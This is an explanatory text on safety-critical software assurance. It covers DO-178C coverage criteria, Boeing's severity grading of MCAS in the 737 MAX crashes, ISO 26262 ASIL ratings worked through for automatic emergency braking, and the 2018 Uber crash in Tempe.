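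Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers first write tests from the requirements and then look for code that those tests missed. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that some of the code serves no purpose. The trim requirement might lead to this code:

```
if (angle_high && flaps_up)
    trim_nose_down();
```

The symbol `&&` means "and", so the program should trim only if both conditions are true. Suppose the programmer typed `||`, which means "or", by mistake. There are four possible tests:

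| Test | `angle_high` | `flaps_up` | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Trims | Trims |
| 2 | False | False | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 3 | True | False | Does nothing | Trims |
| 4 | False | True | Does nothing | Trims |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, which test 1 achieves alone. Decision coverage requires the whole `if` condition to be true at least once and false at least once, which tests 1 and 2 achieve together. The faulty program passes both tests.

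Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the flaps, and tests 1 and 4 differ only in the angle, so the developers need tests 1, 3 and 4. The faulty program fails two of them. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. This makes the criterion practical but still laborious, and only level A requires it.

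RTCA developed these rules over three decades, starting with DO-178 in 1982, when digital computers were replacing analogue equipment in aircraft. DO-178 sorted functions into critical, essential and non-essential. DO-178A followed in 1985 with three software levels. In 1992, DO-178B introduced the five levels, modified condition/decision coverage, and the tables of objectives, which let developers choose their methods as long as they produced the required evidence.

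DO-178C, published in 2011, kept this structure and clarified the objectives. RTCA issued it with companion documents on software tools, model-based development, object-oriented programming and mathematical proof. None of them covers learned components.

### Why a software level has no failure rate

A catastrophic condition has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and software that could cause it is level A. DO-178C rejects inferring a failure rate from a software level, so level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. A safety analyst may put a relay's failure rate into a fault tree, but not a rate derived from a software level.

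The reason is that testing cannot establish such a low rate, and nobody has shown how much each objective contributes to it.

The safety case for the trim system therefore has two parts that do not combine into one number. The fault tree may show that broken sensors, relays and computers cause a runaway less than once in a billion hours. The DO-178C evidence shows that the developers checked the program as carefully as level A requires. The calculation leaves out the chance that the program is wrong, which is the gap Littlewood and Strigini criticised. DO-178C lists no failure rates next to its levels, so it at least avoids the confusion that the table of safety integrity levels can cause.

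Neither part of the case would reveal that the requirements themselves were dangerous.

### How Boeing graded MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, in housings of a new shape. Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Boeing therefore added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down.

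After the crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, including a case in which it moved the stabiliser as far as it was allowed to. Boeing rated this failure condition as major for normal flight.

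The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column. If the movements continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure for it, which includes switching off the trim motor with two cutout switches. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and the FAA's guidance allowed them.

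Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how they responded. Its engineers did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. A falsely high angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had to deal only with the stabiliser movement.

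The limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, this would allow 30 false activations a year. If a crew's failure to respond leads to a crash, crews may fail at most once in 10,000 activations to keep the combined rate within 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The simulator sessions could not have supported such a figure. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a warning sign, when a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic.

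### A stronger function and a single sensor

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the limit on stabiliser movement per activation had risen from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, about half of the available nose-down travel. Two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

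Boeing decided on the change in March 2016. Its pilots then evaluated the hazard again in a simulator and left the rating at major. An international team that the FAA set up to review the certification criticized how Boeing and the FAA handled the revision. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not consistently updated the functional hazard assessment and had not identified how the revised function might add to the crew's workload. The team's chairman described the change as one from "a relatively benign system" to "a much more aggressive system". The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

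The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but a high reading from either could activate MCAS. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor.

The severity rating explains how this design passed certification. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. That rate is just within the limit for a major condition but a hundred times too high for a hazardous one. If Boeing had rated the condition catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design, however reliable the sensor was. At that rate, if MCAS had needed both sensors to read high, and they failed independently, the chance of a false activation would have been about 10⁻¹⁰ in any one hour.

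### The software followed its specification

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The NTSB's account of the flight recorder data, which it took from the preliminary accident report, closely matches the design of MCAS.

| Design of MCAS | Lion Air flight 610 |
|---|---|
| Activates in manual flight, with the flaps fully retracted | The first automatic movement came after the crew had retracted the flaps. The movements resumed after the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes and retracted them again. |
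| Responds to a high reading from either sensor | The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. |
| Tilts the stabiliser to bring the nose down | The stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. |
| Lets the pilots reverse the movement with their trim switches | The pilots trimmed the nose back up. |
| Activates again after five seconds if the reading is still high | The next nose-down movement came about five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. |

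In the last six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times, and the pilots did not fully reverse the last few movements. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing 157 people, after the reading from its left sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the reading from the right one.

In both cases the program received a false sensor reading and responded as its designers had intended it to respond to a correct one. It would have passed a requirements-based test that supplied a high angle of attack and checked that the stabiliser moved. Full modified condition/decision coverage would not have helped, because it shows that each condition affects the decision, not that the sensor reading is correct.

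A higher software level alone would have made little difference, because the error was in the requirements, which allowed one sensor to trigger repeated movements of the stabiliser. Software whose failure is rated major must meet at least level C. Level A would have added nine objectives and more independent verification, mostly to check whether the program meets its requirements.

The purpose of ARP4754 is to find such errors, and Boeing had chosen to follow its 2010 revision, ARP4754A. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted to the FAA. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough whether they still applied. The Indonesian report, as quoted by Malaysiakini, similarly concluded that the design and certification "did not adequately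 consider the likelihood of loss of control of the aircraft".

### Could the pilots have saved the aircraft?

The flight just before the Lion Air crash gave Boeing's assumptions some support. The same aircraft had the same fault on its way from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October, and its crew landed safely. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), the captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, concluded that it was a runaway and used the cutout switches. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

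This shows that the expected response could work, but not that crews would respond immediately. The captain used the switches 2 minutes and 22 seconds after declaring an urgent problem with the instruments, and only after several automatic movements. He also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who had told him that the aircraft was diving.

The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim movements, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Two of the three flights on which the NTSB describes the fault ended in a crash, which is hard to reconcile with a rating that required crews to handle the fault successfully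 almost every time.

The pilots were in effect the backup for MCAS, much as a monitor is the backup for a trim controller. A backup needs to be independent of the failure it protects against, and the pilots were not. A false reading from one sensor activated MCAS and also set off the stick shaker and conflicting alerts, so the crew had the most to deal with when they needed to act.

Other people made mistakes too. The captain who flew the plane from Denpasar to Jakarta did not tell the engineer there about the stick shaker or the cutout switches, and the next crew took off with the same faulty sensor. But safety assessments must allow for such mistakes, because crews and mechanics will always make some.

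### What changed

Boeing revised MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser too far for the pilots to override it with the control column. The first change removes the dependence on one sensor, and the other two limit the harm if both sensors are wrong. None of the changes relies on the pilots identifying the problem quickly.

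The rules for grading changed more slowly. Boeing had worked under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which the agency replaced in August 2024. Under the new guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the crew must verify that pilots will recognise the alerts and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all, and not use crew action as a substitute for sound design. Congress had called for part of this in a 2020 law that told the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times.

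The NTSB had also recommended that the FAA develop robust tools for testing assumptions about pilots. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Assessors may assume that the crew will respond successfully if the alerts are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. An assessor can therefore still lower a failure condition from catastrophic to major by judging that pilots will cope, without estimating the probability that they will not.

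## Automotive safety integrity levels, worked through for emergency braking

Carmakers also start from how bad a failure could be, but they then consider how often a car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how likely people are to avoid the harm. ISO 26262, the standard they follow, combines the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D. A hazard that does not reach A is rated quality management (QM), which means it needs no safety measures beyond ordinary quality control.

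The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 as an adaptation of the general standard, IEC 61508. The second edition, published in December 2018, added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles, according to its part on hazard analysis, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). The third edition is still a draft. The project page for its Part 8, ISO's *Road vehicles*, gives 14 October 2026 as the start of a twelve-week ballot, so voting should run until early January 2027.

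ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that it counts only harm to people, whereas NASA's severity scale also counts the loss of a vehicle. It also leaves out systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a radar that cannot pick out a cyclist in heavy rain. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers these functional insufficiencies.

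### Severity, exposure and controllability

An emergency braking system stops or slows the car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In a simple conventional design, a radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is closing. A program divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes if that time is below a limit, such as 1.5 seconds.

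Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation, because unwanted braking is more dangerous on a motorway than in an empty car park. They then rate the combination for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The definitions below follow *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017), with an illustrative example for each class.

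| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | The car rolls into a shopping trolley |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | Bruises from a slow rear-end collision |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Several broken ribs and a punctured lung |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | The car hits a pedestrian at 60 km/h |
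| E0 | Incredible | An aircraft lands on the motorway ahead |
| E1 | Less than once a year for most drivers | Being towed after a breakdown |
| E2 | A few times a year for most drivers | Driving on snow in a mild climate |
| E3 | Once a month or more for an average driver | Refuelling |
| E4 | Almost every drive | Slowing down for traffic |
| C0 | Controllable in general | The radio suddenly gets louder |
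| C1 | At least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm | The steering jams as the car pulls away from the kerb |
| C2 | At least 90% can usually avoid it | The headlights go out on an unlit road |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid it | The brakes fail at high speed |

Exposure describes the driving situation, not the fault. Snow rates E2 only where it is rare, so an analyst in northern Norway would choose a higher class. In *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) note that an average vehicle may seldom cross railway tracks, but a bus may cross them on every run of its route. They found no guidance in the second edition of ISO 26262 for rating such cases.

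Controllability covers everyone who might prevent the harm, including other drivers and pedestrians.

### From three ratings to a level

Engineers look up the combination in this table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
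| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach gives a shortcut that replaces the table with the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower sum gives QM, as does a zero in any class, whatever the sum. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, half give QM and only one gives D.

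Adding the severity, exposure and controllability numbers makes sense if each step multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor. This is clearest for controllability, where up to 1% of people may fail to avoid the harm in C1 and up to 10% in C2. The other two scales are rougher. In the table, one step of severity can be traded for one step of exposure, although nobody has shown that a death is ten times as bad as a severe injury.

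### Unwanted braking on a motorway

Suppose a car is doing 120 km/h on a motorway, 80 metres behind a lorry doing 90 km/h. The gap is closing at 8.3 metres per second, so the time to collision is 9.6 seconds and emergency braking is unnecessary. Then a memory fault changes the stored gap from 80 metres to 8. The time to collision now appears to be just under a second, and the car brakes hard.

The danger is being hit from behind. Suppose another car is following 30 metres back at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared. By the time the second driver brakes, the gap has shrunk to 21 metres, and it keeps shrinking by 12 metres every second. The cars collide 1.75 seconds later with a speed difference of 43 km/h. A gap of 50 metres would have been just enough to avoid the collision.

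A collision like this could kill, especially if the vehicle behind is a lorry, so the severity is S3. Many people have traffic close behind them on a fast road on almost every drive, so the exposure is E4. Controllability is harder to judge, because following drivers may keep a longer gap, react sooner or change lanes, and the driver of the braking car may be able to override the system with the accelerator. If analysts conclude that at least 90% of people would avoid the harm, they choose C2, which brings the sum to 9 and makes the hazard ASIL C. Otherwise they choose C3, and the hazard is ASIL D.

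Two analysts who disagree only on whether 88% or 92% of people would cope therefore arrive at different levels. In principle, a test could settle the question. By the same reasoning as for failure-free test runs, showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% can cope would take 29 drivers, all of whom succeed. Showing the 99% needed for C1 would take 299, again with no failures. The braking would have to surprise each driver, so nobody could take part twice.

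Published ratings vary by about as much. Becker and colleagues report that SAE International's guidance for cars rates excessive braking B to C. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) rate some types of unintended braking C and some types of unwanted deceleration D.

Engineers then turn the hazard into a safety goal, for example that the system must not brake hard unless a collision is imminent. The goal and every requirement derived from it take the hazard's level. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels.

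### Failure to brake

Now suppose the system's controller stops working without any warning. Traffic has stopped ahead, the driver has not noticed, and the system does not brake. The collision could be just as deadly, so the severity is again S3. But the brake pedal still works, and the driver is supposed to be watching the road. Analysts might decide that the need for emergency braking arises a few times a year (E2) and that at least 90% of drivers would brake in time (C2). The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A, whereas a rating of C1 would give QM.

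However, emergency braking exists for drivers who have not noticed the danger, and they are the least able to step in. C3 would be more realistic for them, which raises the level to B. An analyst could reply that exposure should then include only the occasions when a driver needs emergency braking and is not paying attention. If those are rare enough for E1, the level returns to A.

A better argument for a low level is that the same car without the system would have crashed too. The failure takes away a benefit but adds no new danger, unless the driver pays less attention because they rely on the system.

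SAE International's range for insufficient braking runs from QM to D. Becker and colleagues explain that the range includes brake failures, where pressing the pedal may not help. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that they must guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D, while high decelerations generally need only a lower level.

Under these ratings, preventing false braking is rated ASIL C and braking when necessary is rated ASIL A. Designers can therefore justify a safeguard against false braking even if it makes the system miss a few more real obstacles.

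The ratings would differ on a city bus. Becker and colleagues rated the hazards of emergency braking on a 12-metre bus from A to C. A trained driver makes a failure easier to control, but many passengers are standing. Becker and colleagues cite early research in which people standing without support and facing forwards lost their balance at an average deceleration of 0.13 g, about a sixth of the braking in the motorway example. Emergency braking could injure standing passengers even when it works correctly, and ISO 26262 does not cover that danger because nothing has malfunctioned.

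### What a level demands

ISO sets targets for random hardware failures in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. According to Schildbach, who describes the 2011 edition, random hardware failures may violate an ASIL D safety goal no more often than 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The limit for both ASIL B and ASIL C is 100 FIT. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, these limits would allow 40 false brakings a year at ASIL C and 4 at ASIL D.

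All the hardware involved shares this allowance. If the control unit uses 3 of the 10 FIT allowed at ASIL D, 7 are left for the radar, the wiring and everything else. Schildbach adds that finished systems usually do far better than the targets.

Software has no such target. ISO instead lists methods and marks each one as recommended (+) or highly recommended (++) for each level. These are four of the five methods for testing software units in the 2011 edition, as Khastgir and colleagues reproduce them:

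| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Resource usage test | + | + | + | ++ |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code, if applicable | + | + | ++ | ++ |

A requirements-based test of the braking program might supply a gap of 80 metres and a closing speed of 8.3 metres per second, then check that the program does nothing. A fault injection test would corrupt the stored gap, as in the motorway example, and check that the program detects the error. Resource usage tests measure resources such as memory and processing time. In a back-to-back comparison, developers feed the same inputs to the design model and the finished code, then compare the outputs.

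The fault injection test is the one most likely to reveal this weakness. For unwanted braking, ISO only recommends the test at ASIL C but highly recommends it at ASIL D, so the choice between C2 and C3 can affect whether anyone looks for the fault.

A program's level can also apply to other software on the same control unit. If the braking program shares a unit with a program that only plays a parking chime, developers must build both to the higher level unless they can show that the chime program cannot interfere with the braking program. To prevent interference, they must protect the braking program's memory and guarantee its processing time.

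A carmaker may avoid most of this work by arguing that a component is proven in use, if its record in the field shows few enough incidents. Schildbach gives limits of 1 FIT for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A. ASIL C would need 300 million hours by the earlier rule that a demonstration takes about 3/*r* failure-free hours. A million cars would accumulate those hours in nine months, and the 3 billion hours for ASIL D in seven and a half years. Carmakers can thus collect evidence on a scale that most makers of safety equipment cannot. But the software must stay the same throughout, drivers must report the incidents, and the first fleet to carry the component needs some other justification.

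### Splitting a level between two parts

Developing a complicated program to ASIL D is expensive. ISO therefore allows ASIL decomposition, in which two independent parts can each satisfy the same safety requirement alone. Both parts may then have lower levels than the original requirement.

Engineers write the original level in brackets. B(D) means they develop a part to ASIL B as its share of an ASIL D requirement. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can become B(D) and B(D), C(D) and A(D), or D(D) and QM(D). An ASIL C requirement can become B(C) and A(C), or C(C) and QM(C).

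Suppose analysts have rated unwanted braking ASIL D. The radar controller requests emergency braking, but a second controller with its own camera passes the request to the brakes only if it also detects an obstacle. Either controller alone can prevent false braking, so engineers could develop both to B(D). The bracketed D means that they must still integrate the two parts and check the combination to ASIL D.

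The split is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent. ARP4754 also requires this of a controller and its monitor. If both controllers take the car's speed from one wheel sensor, a false reading could cause both to wrongly detect an imminent crash.

The safeguard makes the system miss more real obstacles. If radar and camera each miss 1 in 50, and do so independently, a system that needs both to agree will miss about 1 in 25. The higher miss rate is acceptable because failure to brake has the lower rating.

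### How consistently analysts rate a hazard

The process depends on three judgements, and experts often disagree about them. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with twelve practitioners from North America and Europe, eight of them specialists in automotive functional safety. They worked in three groups of four and rated two failures of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, one in which it drove into a pedestrian or cyclist and one in which it braked when it should not have.

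In the first round, the groups rated the collision anywhere from A to C and the unwanted braking anywhere from QM to B. The organisers then reshuffled the groups and repeated the exercise. Two groups now rated the collision C, which would have meant applying most of the standard to the pod's software, but the third rated it QM, which would have meant applying none of it.

Khastgir and colleagues next gave the participants rules for deriving severity and controllability from measurable quantities. For example, if the pod hit a pedestrian at more than 16 km/h, the collision was rated S2 if the pedestrian was almost still and S3 if the pedestrian was moving faster. At first, all three groups still gave different levels for each failure. In the last round, they agreed on level A for the unwanted braking but still differed by up to two levels on the collision.

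Even the groups' agreement on the level for unwanted braking was partly accidental, since two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. The organisers had not written rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity and controllability.

Three groups are too few to measure disagreement across the industry. The participants also had little information about the pod, and the organisers had shortened the rules for the workshop. Still, most participants were specialists working from the same table. They attributed the differences to experience, training and culture, and the groups had also started from different assumptions about the pod. Commercial pressure may add a bias in real projects. Khastgir and colleagues write that higher levels cost more, so the industry is always driven towards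 lower ones.

SAE International had already tried to make ratings more consistent in 2015, when it issued J2980, a recommended practice with a method and worked results. The current version, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), covers only collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion, since these generally have the highest levels. Khastgir and colleagues found the 2015 version too limited. It had one table for deriving severity from the speed and type of collision, and no guidance on rating exposure or controllability.

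J2980 gives analysts a common starting point, and a team that rated excessive braking QM would have to justify going below SAE International's range, which starts at B. It helps less with insufficient braking, where the range covers the entire scale. Outsiders can't easily check how carmakers use it, because most don't publish their ratings, for reasons of competition and liability.

### Low levels for hazards that can kill

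In the ASIL table, three of the twelve combinations with S3 are rated QM. A failure that could kill someone may therefore need no special safety measures if the situation is rare enough and people can usually avoid the harm. In aviation, by contrast, the most severe failure condition sets a function's level under ARP4754.

There is a good case for the automotive approach. A fault that matters on every drive will hurt more people than an equally common fault that matters only when a car is on tow, so rating exposure helps developers decide where to spend their limited time. Rating controllability separately also makes explicit an assumption that aviation's severity categories can hide. When Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major, that category already included its assumption that pilots would cope. An automotive analyst who chooses C2 has to claim that at least 90% of people would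 cope, which others can dispute. Schildbach expects the rating to rise to C3 in a car with no driver able to step in.

Analysts can lower the exposure rating (E) by describing the situation in more detail. Unwanted braking on a motorway is S3, E4 and C2, or ASIL C. Unwanted braking on a motorway at night, in heavy rain, with a lorry close behind might be only E2, which gives ASIL A, although the car and the fault are the same. Becker and colleagues stress that situations must be defined broadly enough to prevent this.

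Exposure also works better for random failures than for systematic ones. It measures how often a car is in a situation that would be dangerous if a failure happened at the same time. A worn-out chip is unlikely to fail at that moment, so a rare situation makes harm less likely, but the situation itself may trigger a software fault. Suppose the braking program misreads the gap whenever the car passes an unusual arrangement of steel barriers at roadworks, which the average car does once in ten years. That is E1, and with S3 and C2 the result is QM. But in a fleet of a million cars, the fault would cause hard braking 100,000 times a year, and under C2 up to 10,000 of those cases could end in harm.

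## The 2018 Tempe crash and cars without a driver in control

An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) applies to malfunctions, and it is often low because a driver can step in. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, although nothing in the car had broken. The person in the driver's seat was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging) to drive along mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 72 km/h when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

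### The last six seconds

The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
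| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second delay before braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

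The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore appeared as a series of new objects, none of which seemed to be crossing.

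Even if the system had classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to pedestrians, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

Uber's engineers deliberately made the system wait one second before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began. If the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system did not brake hard even to reduce the speed of impact.

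Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to a little over 50. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, four times as high, it would have been about 35 km/h. An earlier prediction would have made more difference. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

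The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to give one system's commands priority over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also found in track tests that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

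### What an ASIL analysis would have caught

Suppose Uber's engineers had analysed the hazard of the car not braking for someone in the road. The severity would be S3, because a collision at the car's speed can kill. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, which supports an exposure of E4. The level would then be ASIL B if at least 99% of operators would prevent the collision, ASIL C if at least 90% would, and ASIL D otherwise.

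Uber would have had to state how reliable it thought its operators were, and reviewers could have asked for evidence. They could also have checked the design against the safety goal, which would require the car to brake for people in its path. A one-second delay and a disabled backup are hard to reconcile with that goal.

The analysis would probably have missed the discarded tracking history. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its software followed the design. If the requirements had specified a new track after each change of class, the software would have passed its tests even at ASIL D. MCAS had the same weakness, and Boeing also relied on people to cope.

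*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limitation of ISO 26262, which starts from the intended function and counts only deviations from it as malfunctions. If nobody has specified that a car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed is not a malfunction under the standard.

They see a bigger obstacle in the principle that developers must correct every known error. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre. Developers can improve the detector, but thorough testing will always find cases where it fails. Under ISO 26262, developers can accept a small failure rate for a chip but have no comparable way to accept one for a detector.

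### Hazards without a malfunction

The Tempe car could not track a person pushing a bicycle. This was a functional insufficiency, a limit on what a system can do even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers such insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse by drivers.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous for the system. These are illustrative examples for a car like Uber's:

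| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crosswalk, for whom the car stops | A pedestrian crossing elsewhere, whose path the system often fails to predict |
| Unknown | A style of coat that nobody has tested but that causes no trouble | A person pushing a bicycle, whose classification keeps changing |

Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. Uber did both after the crash, changing the software to keep the tracking history and cutting the maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, track tests and road driving. They can never be sure they have found every one, so they must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

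Uber's engineers knew that people cross away from crosswalks, since they trained operators with motorised dummies that behaved like pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Uber relied on the operator to control that hazard. Its engineers may not have known how badly the system handled a person pushing a bicycle.

Road testing had given little assurance about the rest. Uber's cars had driven the 18-kilometre route about 50,000 times. Even if the software had never changed, that many trips without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one death in about 17,000 trips, or 300,000 kilometres. American drivers average more than 100 million kilometres per road death.

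Functional insufficiencies also matter in components that need no ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. But a learned component might wrongly report that a road is suitable, and the driver might let go just when the car needs steering. They gave this hazard a severity of S2 and a controllability of C2, so under ISO 21448 developers must still assess the remaining risk. With those two ratings, a hazard is QM only if its exposure is E2 or lower.

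Learned components also make it harder to find out what the developers have overlooked. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that some assumptions behind such a system are implicit in its training data, and nobody has written them down. It recommends comparing operating data with the training data so that developers notice when those assumptions no longer hold.

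### When nobody is ready to take over

SAE International divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within its operational design domain.

An attentive driver makes the lower levels of driving automation much easier to engineer. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. The driver could not control a violent turn of the wheel, so preventing one requires ASIL D, but a simple limit on steering force can do this without recognising anything on the road. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so the complicated part that recognises lane markings may need only QM and, in their example, could fail once in 1,000 hours.

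At Level 3 and above, a gentle drift can be as dangerous as a violent turn, because there may be nobody watching the road. The controllability rating moves towards C3, which raises many ASILs by one or two levels. A potentially fatal failure in an everyday situation rises from ASIL B at C1 to ASIL D at C3.

Exposure can rise too, because an automated car must brake for every obstacle on every trip, not only those a driver misses. A failure to brake then goes from ASIL A (S3, E2, C2) to ASIL D (S3, E4, C3). The rating for unwanted braking may change less, because its controllability also depends on the drivers behind.

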